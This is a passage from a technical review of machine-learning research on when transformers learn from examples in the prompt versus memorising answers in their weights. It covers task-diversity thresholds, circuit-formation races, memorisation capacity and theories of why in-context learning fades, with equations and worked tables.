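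Bratulić and colleagues explain this by how the circuit forms. Neither of its two heads is useful without the other, so the network has trouble learning either one first. If the images are identical, recognising a match is almost trivial, and the network mainly has to learn to link each image to its label. This explains well why ICL appears more easily. It explains less clearly why an easier start would make ICL last, but Singh and colleagues' account of the long-run advantage provides a reason.

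Bratulić and colleagues also point out that text is full of exact repetitions, and suggest that this is why ICL is stable in language models. This is a reasonable guess, since a repeated word usually produces exactly the same tokens. But a prompt can also refer to Canberra as "the Australian capital", and connecting the two names requires the harder kind of matching.

Exact matches can also lead a network to learn strategies that generalise poorly. Zucchet and colleagues found that with too much repetition within the context, networks learned, for example, to choose whichever answer appeared most often. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in fine-tuned language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Models that always trained with examples similar to the query learned less of the task in their weights and were more likely to copy answers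 from irrelevant examples. A network may need some poor matches in training to learn when not to copy.

### Does the result carry over to larger networks?

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with identical images in the 12-layer network from 2023. ICL again persisted, with no sign of decline after about 400 million prompts. In the comparison run with different drawings, reliance on the context had started to fall but had not disappeared. Identical images therefore at least delay the decline in a larger network. The longest runs in 2023 were four times as long, however, so ICL might still decline later in training.

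The check on the 12-layer network also tested only behaviour. Nobody has shown that a larger network reuses its induction heads for CIWL as the two-layer network does. The 2023 experiments suggested that MLPs do part of the memorising in the 12-layer network, but the two-layer network has no MLPs. It must store its associations in the attention layers and the weights that convert inputs and outputs, which may make it more likely to reuse its induction heads.

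Even at two layers, the result depends on design details. ICL appeared only when the network learned its own way of representing positions in the prompt, and not with two standard alternatives, although larger networks can learn ICL with them. Adding MLPs left the pattern similar in the main setting. But with five drawings per class instead of 20, ICL faded and then came back, so Singh and colleagues could not tell which strategy the network would end up using.

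ICL also fades in networks with a single attention layer, so a shared second layer can't be necessary for transience. Dragutinović and colleagues compared the weights of such a network at the peak of ICL and at the end of training. At the peak, the weights resembled a known procedure for learning from the examples in the prompt. By the end, they no longer resembled it, and the researchers could not easily interpret the new solution.

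Evidence from real language models is less direct. Minegishi and colleagues examined attention in the 48-layer GPT2-XL as it classified the sentiment of film reviews from two labelled examples. Earlier layers linked each label to its review, and later layers attended from the query to the labels. This order resembles the steps in their small network, but attention patterns alone don't show that the model relies on the same circuit. Minegishi and colleagues also suggest that circuits like their second-stage hybrid could explain why language models often still do well on prompts with shuffled labels.

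Yin and Steinhardt provide evidence that heads change roles while a language model trains. Some induction heads became function-vector heads, and none changed in the other direction. But both kinds of head use the context, so this change is not evidence that stored answers are replacing in-context learning. It resembles the change in the two-layer network only in that an existing head takes on a new function.

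## How many different tasks must the data contain before memorising them stops paying?

A small, repeated set of tasks makes training data predictable, much as a small set of characters does. If every prompt gives new examples of one of 50 rules, a network can memorise all 50 and work out which one the prompt follows. With 50 million rules, memorising them all would be much harder, and a general method for inferring a rule from examples would be almost as accurate.

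Researchers have mostly studied this trade-off with linear regression because they can calculate the best possible answer both for a model that knows the training tasks and for one that doesn't.

### Two ideal predictors

The regression task that Turnbull and Simon used comes from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each hidden rule, or task, is a vector w of D numbers. A prompt contains inputs x_j, also vectors of D numbers, and outputs y_j = w·x_j plus random noise with variance σ². The training data use a fixed set of M tasks, drawn at random from a normal distribution before training.

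The memorising predictor assumes that the prompt follows one of these M tasks. It estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks, and gives more weight to those that fit the examples better:

$$\hat{w}_{\mathrm{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\left(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

The generalising predictor assumes that w could be any vector from the normal distribution. The best estimate is then ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples and shrinks the result slightly towards zero:

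$$\hat{w}_{\mathrm{gen}}=(X^{T}X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^{T}y$$

Here X stacks the inputs, y stacks the outputs and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks don't appear in this formula, so it works equally well for new tasks.

The following example, which is not from the paper, uses one-dimensional inputs, so each task is a slope. The training data contain two tasks, with slopes of 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25.

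| Examples in the prompt (x, y) | True slope | Memorising estimate | Generalising estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| (1, 1.2), (2, 1.7) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| (1, 3.1), (2, 5.9) | 3 | 1.00 | 2.84 |

One example close to zero gives little information about the slope, so both estimates stay near zero. Two better examples are enough for the memorising predictor to identify the slope of 1 almost perfectly, while noise still affects the generalising predictor's estimate. But if the true slope is 3, the memorising predictor settles on the nearest slope it has stored.

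The memorising predictor uses the prompt to choose between the stored tasks, so it isn't pure in-weights learning (IWL). It also differs from context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which takes the possible answers from the prompt. A regression model that switches from generalising to memorising still uses the examples in its prompt, and a user would notice the change only on an unfamiliar task.

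### The diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with vectors of length 128 on eight-dimensional tasks. Each run used 128 million prompts, with up to 16 examples per prompt. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it increasingly outperformed the memorising predictor on new tasks but had a higher error on the training tasks. With 32,768 training tasks, it matched ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorising predictor failed.

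The researchers then doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts without adding tasks, so the model saw each task more often. Up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, this encouraged memorising, as expected. Above the threshold, the extra training moved the model closer to ridge regression, even though the model had already seen each task thousands of times.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised the tasks but could not tell them apart precisely. They built a blurred memorising predictor, which replaces each stored task with a cloud of similar ones. Even with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, this predictor did worse than the transformer.

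Another possibility is that the model would have memorised if training had lasted longer. The researchers checked this with a four-layer model with vectors of length 64, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. They trained it on about a billion prompts. With up to 1,024 tasks, the model first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The turning point came later when there were more tasks, roughly in proportion to

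$$M^{0.47}$$

so four times as many tasks about doubled the time. With more than 1,024 tasks, the model kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, even though the formula predicted a turning point within the run. This break in the pattern is the best evidence that something other than training time changes at high diversity. But the runs were still finite, and the learning rate fell towards the end of each one, which gave the model less opportunity to change late in training.

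The threshold rose only modestly for harder tasks, from about 2^14 at eight dimensions to 2^15 at 16 and 2^16 at 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space rises exponentially with dimension, so the model's ability to generalise can't be explained just by the training tasks lying close to every possible new one. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made the model less accurate.

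Larger models sometimes had higher thresholds, but models probably don't start to generalise simply because they run out of room for more tasks. By the usual formula for transformers of this type, the eight-layer model has about 1.6 million weights and the four-layer one about 200,000. Their thresholds also differ by a factor of about eight, which fits that explanation. But making the eight-layer model wider didn't raise its threshold. And 32,768 tasks amount to only about 262,000 numbers, far fewer than the model's weights, though the model may need many weights to store each number in a usable form.

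### Accuracy against complexity

Memorising always gives the lowest error on the training tasks, so it is puzzling that a model generalises at all. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. It treats the model's output as a mixture of the two ideal predictions:

$$\hat{y}=p\,\hat{y}_{\mathrm{mem}}+(1-p)\,\hat{y}_{\mathrm{gen}}$$

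The weight p depends on how long training has lasted and how many tasks there are:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-C,\qquad C=\ln 2\left(K_{\mathrm{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\mathrm{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$$

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average error is on the training tasks. K measures the complexity of a predictor. The researchers estimated it by compressing the predictor's code and any tasks it stores, and recording the size of the result. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the trained networks. (None of these is related to the earlier uses of the same letters.)

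Early in training N is small, so the complexity term C dominates and the model generalises. The other term grows with N, and memorising takes over when the two are equal, at

$$N^{*}=\left(\frac{C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

More tasks delay the switch in two ways. They increase C, because the memorising predictor has more to store, and they reduce ΔL, because the two predictors' answers become more similar. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling C and halving ΔL would make the switch happen 16 times later.

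The researchers tested the formula on small transformers with vectors of length 64. They used three kinds of problem: regression, classification and a simpler one in which the model estimates how common each colour of ball is in an urn. Across 72 set-ups, they trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. With three constants fitted per set-up, the formula predicted the networks' outputs throughout training, except for a short initial period. In regression, the predictions explained 97 per cent of the variation on average.

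This is strong evidence that the two predictors describe the networks' behaviour well. The evidence for the measure of complexity is weaker. In three classification set-ups, the compressed sizes were nearly equal when there were few tasks, so the formula couldn't explain why the networks memorised so readily. The researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising code by five to get a good fit. The classification task also differs from the other two because its memorising predictor ignores the labelled examples, which makes it pure IWL.

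Wider networks memorised more and had a lower fitted complexity penalty. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues, who found higher thresholds when they enlarged their small model.

### Does memorising continue above the threshold?

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explicitly rejects the claim that a model above the threshold only gets closer to the generalising predictor. Its evidence uses relative distance:

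$$d_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

Here d is the distance between two sets of predictions, h is the trained network, and G and M are the generalising and memorising predictors. A relative distance of 0 means the network matches the generalising predictor, and 1 means it matches the memorising one. With 256 or 512 regression tasks, the networks generalised throughout a run of 100,000 steps, but their relative distance rose steadily.

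This is consistent with what Raventós and colleagues measured. Suppose G and M are 6 units apart, and a network starts 5 units from G and 9 from M. If it moves to 3 units from G and 5 from M, it has got closer to G, as Raventós and colleagues would report. But its relative distance has doubled from 0.17 to 0.33, because it has approached M faster. Such a rise shows that the network is learning something about the particular training tasks, but not that memorising will eventually dominate.

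Raventós and colleagues had already seen their four-layer model move away from ridge regression with up to 1,024 tasks. The new regression experiments used at most 4,096 tasks, so they barely reach the range in which the 2023 paper reported lasting generalisation. The two studies also used different noise levels and prompt lengths, which could shift the threshold, and nobody has repeated the disputed measurement with tens of thousands of tasks.

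Longer runs on the urn task give better evidence that diversity can delay memorising rather than prevent it. Networks trained on 256 tasks for 2 million steps and on 512 tasks for 10 million steps both eventually switched to memorising, though later than the formula predicted. These runs used a learning rate that fell slowly during training. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway between the two predictors.

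According to the formula, memorising has at least a small advantage for any finite number of tasks, so the model must eventually switch from in-context learning to memorising. The advantage could be so small that the switch wouldn't appear in any realistic amount of training, and the paper notes that the time could approach infinity. However, the formula doesn't limit how many tasks a network can store.

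### When a network runs out of capacity

Such a maximum is central to Gibson, Cui and Reddy's account in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). They used the Markov-chain task from Park and colleagues' experiments, in which a model predicts which of ten states comes next, either by counting transitions in the prompt or by recognising one of the training chains. Their network had two layers and vectors of length 64, and they identified two critical numbers of chains.

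The network started memorising before it had learned to count transitions unless the data contained more than about 94 chains. This boundary seems to depend on which circuit forms faster. Among 64 networks trained on exactly 94 chains and differing only in their random starting weights, some soon learned to count transitions and others never did. Slowing the learning of one step in the counting circuit roughly doubled the boundary. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which made memorising easier, raised it about tenfold.

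The upper limit is the one that bears on permanence. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains memorising never takes over, however long training lasts. They couldn't observe this directly, because the training error was still falling slowly when the runs ended. Instead they measured how long a network went on generalising before its training error fell below the level that counting alone can reach. For K chains, this time grew approximately as

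$$\Delta\tau\propto(7000-K)^{-2}$$

If we ignore a small correction in the fit, the time is 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000, 3,600 times as long with 6,900, and infinite with 7,000. A separate estimate used the share of chains that the network memorised, which declined beyond about 256 chains and would reach zero at around 5,000 if the trend continued. The 7,000 and 5,000 figures are both extrapolations from shorter runs with fewer chains, but they come from different measurements and are similar.

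The researchers also traced how the network memorises:

1. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states.
2. The second attention layer averages these codes over the prompt, which produces a "task vector" that identifies the chain.
3. The final MLP combines the task vector with the current state and produces the stored probabilities for the next one.

To confirm this, they took the task vector from a prompt generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a prompt from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain. This circuit therefore depends on the prompt, even though the answers come from the weights.

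In a simplified version of the circuit, the maximum number of chains hardly depended on the first step. It rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, until the vector was long enough to hold a full set of transition probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from the final MLP cut the maximum to about a tenth. The main difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving the right probabilities, not recognising the chain. A rough count makes such a limit plausible, since 7,000 chains with 90 independent probabilities each have 630,000 in total, while a transformer of this size with MLPs of the usual width has only about 100,000 weights.

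On this account, whether generalisation is permanent depends on the network as well as the dataset. This two-layer model might never memorise a set of 10,000 chains that a much larger model might memorise easily.

### Generalising as unfinished memorising

Turnbull and Simon, whose models learned simple parts of the memorising solution before complicated ones, dispute the importance of the number of tasks itself. In their analysis, the simple parts depend only on the average of the training tasks and their covariance, which describes how the tasks are spread out. The complicated parts depend on higher-order statistics such as skewness and kurtosis. An average and a covariance fully describe a normal distribution, so a model that has learned only the simple parts behaves almost as if the task could be any vector from the normal distribution.

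Such a model only approximates ridge regression. With L examples and d dimensions, it recovers about

$$\frac{L}{L+d+1}$$

of the true task vector. This is 64 per cent with 16 examples in eight dimensions, and 96 per cent with 96 examples in three.

On this account, adding random tasks helps because it brings their statistics closer to those of the normal distribution. A few carefully chosen tasks should then work as well as many random ones. Turnbull and Simon tested this with four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have an average of zero and an equal spread in every direction. A network with fixed random features learned to handle new tasks almost perfectly and still hadn't memorised the four training tasks after a billion prompts. They expect it would memorise them with unlimited data.

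A network with fixed features is unusually slow to learn complicated functions, so a transformer might memorise four tasks quickly. The same slowness would explain why similar networks came close to ridge regression with only 64 random tasks, while Raventós and colleagues' transformer still memorised at that number. The experiment with 12-layer transformers is more relevant. When trained on 256 tasks, they either memorised them or kept generalising, depending on the tasks' kurtosis, and a threshold based only on the number of tasks can't explain that difference. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* also looked beyond the number of tasks, using a different measure of diversity, and found a similar change from a specialised solution to one that generalises more widely.

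One result from Raventós and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this theory. They also drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a normal one. Above the threshold, the transformer matched the best predictor for that distribution, whereas a model that used only the tasks' average and covariance would have performed ridge regression. The transformer had apparently learned higher-order statistics of the whole family of tasks without memorising individual tasks. Turnbull and Simon's theory assumes normally distributed tasks, so it would need extending to explain why learning stopped at that point.

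Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, also found that a network learns some parts of a solution faster than others. They used a single attention layer without the softmax function, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The weights move independently along a set of directions determined by the training data:

$$z_i(t)=e^{-\Lambda_i t}z_i(0)+\left(1-e^{-\Lambda_i t}\right)\frac{b_i}{\Lambda_i}$$

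Here z_i is the position of the weights along direction i, and t is training time. Λ_i is how strongly the data constrain that direction, and b_i / Λ_i is the final value of z_i. The weights settle first along the directions that the data constrain most strongly.

Each of the P training prompts in this model has its own task, so P is also the number of tasks. The network has D(D+1) relevant weights, or 420 for 20-dimensional inputs. If P is smaller than this and there is no penalty on large weights, some Λ_i are zero, and training never changes the weights in the corresponding directions. The network can then fit every training prompt exactly without having learned to do regression. With enough varied prompts, the training data constrain the weights in every direction.

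Memorising here means fitting individual prompts rather than storing a reusable list of tasks. Turnbull and Simon note that attention without softmax cannot represent the memorising predictor at all, so these models can't switch from generalising to memorising. Bai and Huang can therefore calculate exactly how such a network learns to generalise, but their model can't show whether a full transformer would later lose that ability.

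The network's design also affects when memorising is worthwhile. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) compared two simple attention models on nonlinear tasks in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*. The model with fixed features could reach a lower error on familiar tasks when training included few tasks and many prompts. The model that learned part of its nonlinear processing usually needed fewer prompts.

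### Permanent generalisation or a long delay?

In every account, more varied tasks postpone memorising, but the accounts differ on what would happen if a network trained forever on a large but finite set of tasks.

| Account | Why diversity favours generalising | Result of unlimited training |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Training leads to a different solution above the threshold | Generalisation lasts |
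| *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* | Memorising becomes more complex and less useful | Memorising wins, perhaps after an impractically long time |
| Gibson and colleagues | The network can't store and retrieve so many tasks | Generalisation lasts above the network's limit |
| Turnbull and Simon | The training tasks' statistics resemble those of the whole family | Memorising eventually wins |

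Raventós and colleagues have some evidence that the solutions differ. They gradually blended the weights of models trained on a large set of tasks with those of a model trained on unlimited tasks. The error stayed low throughout, which suggests that training had led them to the same region of possible solutions. When they instead used a model trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks, the error rose substantially. But the models had only been trained for a limited time, and a model could still drift slowly out of the region with more training.

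Longer runs alone can't settle whether the network lacks the capacity to memorise or only the time, because it might still switch after the experiment ends. Enlarging its final MLP would be more informative. If capacity is the obstacle, a network that keeps generalising on 10,000 chains should start to memorise them after this change. If only time is the obstacle, the original network should eventually memorise them too. Gibson and colleagues' simplified circuit supports the capacity explanation, but they didn't run this comparison on the complete transformer.

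A network of fixed size probably has a permanent limit on how many tasks it can memorise, since training can't produce a solution that the network can't represent. That limit may be far above the thresholds seen in short runs, especially in regression, where each task takes only a few numbers to store. All of these experiments also made every training task equally common. If a few tasks made up most of the data, a network might memorise those and still need a general method for the rest, as some networks did with Zipfian data.

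## What decides which solution is learned first and when the model switches?

A network may learn to use its context first even if it has room to memorise all its training data. It is likely to switch strategies later only if the one it learns faster is less accurate after very long training. If the same strategy is both quicker to learn and more accurate in the end, the network should keep it.

Many experiments test a network at only one point in training. If the network still copies from its context after 6 million prompts, it is hard to tell whether this is because copying is more accurate or because the network hasn't finished memorising.

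### Choosing the more accurate predictor

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, concentrate on accuracy. (The first author is Bryan Chan. Stephanie Chan led the 2022 Omniglot experiments.) Their theoretical model mixes two predictions:

$$f(\tilde{x})=\alpha(\tilde{x})\,g(x)+\left(1-\alpha(\tilde{x})\right)h(\tilde{x})$$

Here x is the query and x̃ is the whole prompt. The in-weights predictor g stores a separate answer for each query and ignores the rest of the prompt. The in-context predictor h averages the labels in the prompt, with more weight on items that resemble the query, as a simple induction head would. The gate α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from prompt to prompt. (It has nothing to do with stability.)

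The error of g depends on how often the query has appeared in training. With C possible labels and n appearances, its error above the unavoidable minimum is roughly

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

which falls towards zero as n grows. The error of h doesn't depend on n, but it can't fall below a certain level, because wrong labels in the prompt always get some attention. If k of the L labels are wrong for the query, the error is at least

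$$\frac{k(1-\epsilon C)}{k+(L-k)e^{2\sqrt{B}}}+\epsilon(C-1)$$

where B limits how sharply h can focus on the best match, and ε is a small probability that h gives to every label.

The following calculation uses the paper's illustrative values of ten labels, eight pairs, B = 1 and ε = 0.001. If three of the eight pairs match the query, the error of copying is at least 0.19. Memory should have a lower error after the item has appeared about 120 times. An item that accounts for 1 in 20 queries reaches that count after 2,400 prompts, while one that accounts for 1 in 16,000 needs about 1.9 million. The theory therefore predicts that the model will use in-context learning (ICL) on rare items, then gradually lose ICL as even those items accumulate appearances.

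The permanent disadvantage of copying comes largely from the limit on B. If B rises from 1 to 25, the minimum error in this example drops from 0.19 to about 0.009. A real network can sharpen its attention during training, so the theory doesn't establish that memory must eventually replace copying.

### How training could find the better predictor

Training gives a network no direct measure of which predictor will do better on future prompts, but each new prompt tests the network before the network learns from it. Bryan Chan and colleagues use these tests to connect their theory to training through a quantity called regret. Regret is the total error a model makes while learning, minus the total error it would have made with the best fixed settings, chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of prompts, the average error approaches that of the best settings. With gradient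 descent, regret grows this slowly on simple enough problems.

The best gate in hindsight picks whichever predictor has the lower total error on a given input, so early mistakes can delay a switch. Suppose copying has a constant error of 0.2, while memory has an error of 1 for the first 100 prompts and 0 after that. Memory is more accurate from prompt 101, but its total error is lower than copying's only after prompt 500.

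In the basic version of the analysis, the gate stores a separate setting for each distinct prompt, and the bound on its regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of distinct prompts and the total number of prompts. If every prompt is new, as is nearly true in Omniglot, the bound grows as fast as the number of prompts and guarantees nothing. According to the paper's appendix, a gate with a limited number of parameters could avoid this problem if it can still separate the prompts that suit each predictor. The analysis also does not account for how hard it is to learn to copy.

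The predictions mostly held in two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. The task had ten classes, five of which made up 90 per cent of the queries. To estimate how well copying and memorising could each do, the researchers trained one network only on prompts with a match for the query and another only on prompts without one. They trained a third network on a mixture in which 90 per cent of prompts had a match. As the training set grew from 64 to about a million prompts, the memorising network caught up with the copying one, and the third network lost ICL. It lost ICL sooner on the common classes, so for a time it memorised those and copied labels for the rare ones. Doubling the noise in the items made them harder to memorise, and ICL no longer faded.

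They found a similar pattern in Omniglot with 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones. In-context learning appeared only for the rare characters and later faded. Each rare character was the query about 200 times in 100,000 training steps, whereas a common one reached that number within about 200 steps. The model had therefore memorized the common characters before copying from the context could become useful for them.

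One Omniglot result contradicts the theory. With very noisy images, the memorising network never became more accurate than the copying one, yet the third network still lost ICL as the training set grew. Something other than a comparison of errors must have caused this.

The theory also makes no clear prediction when both strategies can be perfect. Bryan Chan and colleagues tested this case with noise-free items and a match in every prompt. With ten classes and one labelled item per prompt, ICL lasted through millions of training steps. In Omniglot, with two labelled characters per prompt, it weakened but did not disappear. Predicting these results requires knowing which strategy has the smaller remaining error, which the researchers had no reliable way to measure.

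### A race between two circuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, instead explain the outcome by how fast each solution is learned. Their network has one attention layer followed by an MLP. Each prompt contains 100 items labeled +1 or −1, and the query is an exact copy of one of them. The training data contain K different items, each with a permanent label.

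The network memorised the items and never learned to copy when there were far fewer than 10,000 of them, but it learned to copy and showed no in-weights learning (IWL) when there were far more. An MLP trained separately could memorise 10,000 items almost perfectly, so lack of capacity can't explain why the network started to copy.

The theory assumes that the MLP does all the memorising, that attention does all the copying, and that the network simply adds their scores. It also assumes that two numbers are enough to describe the copying circuit. The number β is how strongly the query attends to its copy, and w is how strongly the copied label affects the answer. Early in training they change according to

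$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right),\qquad\frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

N is the number of labelled items in the prompt, and c₁ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. c₂ also depends on the MLP and lies between 0 and 1. At the start, the MLP performs at chance and c₁ is one half. As the MLP memorises, c₁ falls and the copying circuit develops more slowly. If c₁ reaches zero first, the circuit never forms. The MLP memorises at nearly its normal speed until copying starts to work.

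If there are too many items to memorise, c₁ stays near one half, and ICL appears after a time of about

$$t_{\mathrm{ICL}}\approx\sqrt{2\pi}\,N\,e^{-\beta_0}$$

where β₀ is the starting value of β. With fewer items, ICL appears only if

$$t_{\mathrm{ICL}}<I_K(\infty),\qquad I_K(\infty)=2\int_0^{\infty}c_1(t)\,dt$$

The integral adds up the error left for the copying circuit to learn from until the MLP has memorised everything, so it acts as a measure of how long memorising takes. Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs in isolation and found that the integral grows roughly as K to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long to memorise.

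Setting the two times equal gives the number of items at which networks change from memorising to copying:

$$K^{*}\propto N^{1/0.7}\approx N^{1.43}$$

The exponent measured in the transformers was 1.41. This strongly supports the theory because the 0.7 came from separate experiments without attention. Doubling the prompt length makes copying slower to learn, so the training data need about 2.7 times as many items for the model to learn copying first.

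The theory also explains why identical training can have opposite results. The time to learn copying depends exponentially on the starting value β₀, so it would differ by a factor of 2.7 between starting values of 0.5 and −0.5. In about 250 runs close to the threshold, networks either learned to copy fairly early or never did.

Small regularities in the prompts also matter. In an ordinary prompt, one label is usually a little more common than the other, and so slightly more likely to be right. Even early in training, the network can therefore improve its predictions by using labels from the context. When Nguyen and Reddy put exactly 50 of each label in every prompt, many more runs failed to learn copying.

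Gibson and colleagues give a related explanation for the split between runs in their Markov-chain task. If the network's answer is a mixture of two circuits with weights ϑ and 1 − ϑ, each circuit's training signal is multiplied by its own weight. A circuit that is slightly ahead therefore gets more weight and learns faster, even if the other would have been more accurate in the end. Bryan Chan and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this effect, because their procedure trains each predictor on its own error regardless of what the gate does. A real network learns from the error of its combined answer, so a circuit's weight in that answer affects how fast it learns.

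### Why copying may last once it has formed

In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, slow memorising isn't enough to make ICL fade. Once copying works, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to e to the power −w, and memorising slows down greatly. Without a penalty on large weights, w continues to grow, if ever more slowly, and the network keeps its ICL. With a penalty of strength λ on w, the value of w settles where

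$$w\,e^{w}=\frac{c_3}{\lambda}$$

Here c₃ measures how much the MLP still has to memorise. For example, if λ is 0.001, w falls from about 3.4 to 0.6 as c₃ falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The penalty gradually removes a copying circuit that the network no longer needs. The transformers also lost ICL when the researchers penalised the attention weights more heavily than the MLP.

This can't fully explain why ICL fades, because the 12-layer networks studied in 2023 lost it without any penalty. The difference may be that Nguyen and Reddy always included an exact copy of the query in the prompt, which also made ICL last in Singh and colleagues' Omniglot experiments. With exact copies, ICL may fade only if something else, such as a penalty, weakens the copying circuit.

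### Measuring what each strategy costs to learn

Ku and colleagues tried to measure the cost of acquiring each strategy. They used prequential codelength, which adds up a model's error on each piece of data before the model has learned from it:

$$L(D)=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P\left(y_t\mid x_t;\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

Here θ_{t−1} is the model's weights after training on the first t − 1 pieces of data. A model that learns quickly soon stops making large errors, so its total is low. The same kind of running total determines the best gate in Bryan Chan and colleagues' theory.

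Ku and colleagues measured how much error networks accumulate while learning each solution. For ICL, they trained networks on tasks that changed completely at every step and came with perfect examples. For IWL, they used tasks that never changed and came with unreliable examples. Over 50,000 steps, ICL had the lower total error in Omniglot, while IWL had the lower total in the wave task. This makes sense because memorising Omniglot means learning 1,623 arbitrary labels, whereas copying a label from the context only requires the network to match two drawings. In the wave task, the network only has to memorise a single curve, while using the context requires it to work out a new curve from ten points.

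Networks that could use either strategy started with the one that was easier to learn. When the labels in Omniglot never changed, the networks relied on the context first and moved towards their weights later. The order was reversed in the wave task at a stability of 0.8, where they moved from their weights towards the context, most strongly when the examples had little noise.

At that level of stability, the early solution was probably an average wave rather than an accurate memory of the current one. A rough calculation from the task's drift rule gives the best single wave a typical error of about 0.4, compared with 0.7 for always answering zero. Learning that wave quickly removes much of the error, but clean examples allow far greater accuracy. The measurement of learning difficulty used a wave that never changed, so it only approximates the difficulty of this first step.

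### Fewer characters reverse the order

Ku and colleagues made memorising easier by cutting the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to 100, at a stability of 0.999 and with prompts that were right 95 per cent of the time. Networks had relied mainly on the context throughout training with the full set, but with 100 characters they relied first on memory and later on the context.

The researchers explain the change through the coupon collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every member of a set. For M equally likely characters, the average is about

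$$M\left(\ln M+0.58\right)$$

This is roughly 12,900 queries for 1,623 characters and 520 for 100. At 128 queries per step, every character would appear at least once within about 100 steps in the first case and 4 in the second. Both are a tiny part of a 50,000-step run, so seeing each character once can't be the main difficulty. The network needs many repetitions of each label, and when the number of repetitions is large, the total number of queries grows roughly in proportion to M. Memorising 1,623 characters would then take about 16 times as many queries as memorising 100.

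This is good evidence that an easier memory solution can be learned first. But using fewer characters also keeps the stored labels more up to date and gives the network less variety to learn matching from, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of easier memorising. Easier memorising also can't explain why the network later switches to using the context. The falling learning rate may be partly responsible for that switch.

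### Learning to ignore what is typical

Lee (2025), in *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting*, found a similar move towards the context in a linear regression task. The rules behind the prompts vary around an average rule μ. A model can use this average, which it has stored in its weights, or it can use the rule w that the examples in the prompt follow. In a one-layer transformer without the softmax function, Lee reduces the model's estimate to

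$$\hat{w}\propto\alpha\mu+\kappa w$$

where α is the strength of the stored average and κ is the strength of the context. Both grow at first. Later κ continues to grow while α shrinks to zero, which Lee calls "prior forgetting".

A simplified version, which is not from the paper, shows why. In it, the examples reveal w exactly, and the estimate is aμ + kw. For any k, the training error is lowest when a = 1 − k. The stored average therefore helps only while the model doesn't fully use the context. The table gives the errors relative to the variance of the rules.

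| Use of context, k | Best use of average, a | Error when the query follows the examples' rule | Error when the query follows another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

During training, the examples and the query always follow the same rule, so training rewards relying entirely on the context. Lee tested the model on prompts in which the query follows a different rule from the same family. The error on these prompts fell while the model was learning the average, then rose as it came to rely on the examples. Lee calls this rise "in-context overfitting" and also found it in a practical transformer.

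A rising test error is therefore ambiguous. In Bai and Huang's solvable model, which also has no softmax, the training error always falls, but with few tasks the test error rises because the model has memorised its training prompts. In Lee's model, the test error rises because the model relies on misleading examples. Researchers need to know what their test changes to tell whether a model has moved toward in-context learning or toward solutions stored in its weights.

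Lee's result is a limited exception to the usual direction of replacement. The stored information is a single average rule, and a model without softmax could not have returned to detailed memories later, whatever the data. Minegishi and colleagues' three-label task also led a network to rely more on its context, but stored labels were never sufficient for that task. In all these cases except the one with 100 characters, the network first learned a crude stored solution and then a better one that used the context.

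### What the theories predict when answers become more stable

Only Ku and colleagues varied stability directly, so the other predictions in this table extend the theories to changes in stability. All the predictions are for accurate prompts.

| Account | What greater stability does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryan Chan and colleagues | Makes stored answers more accurate | Common items move to memory first, if copying has a larger remaining error |
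| Nguyen and Reddy | Leaves less error for copying to learn from | ICL forms later or not at all, but lasts if it forms and no penalty weakens it |
| Ku and colleagues | Favours memory in the long run | The cheaper strategy comes first, whatever the long-run winner |
| Singh and colleagues | Lets the network build parts that copying can reuse | ICL forms more easily and may later give way |

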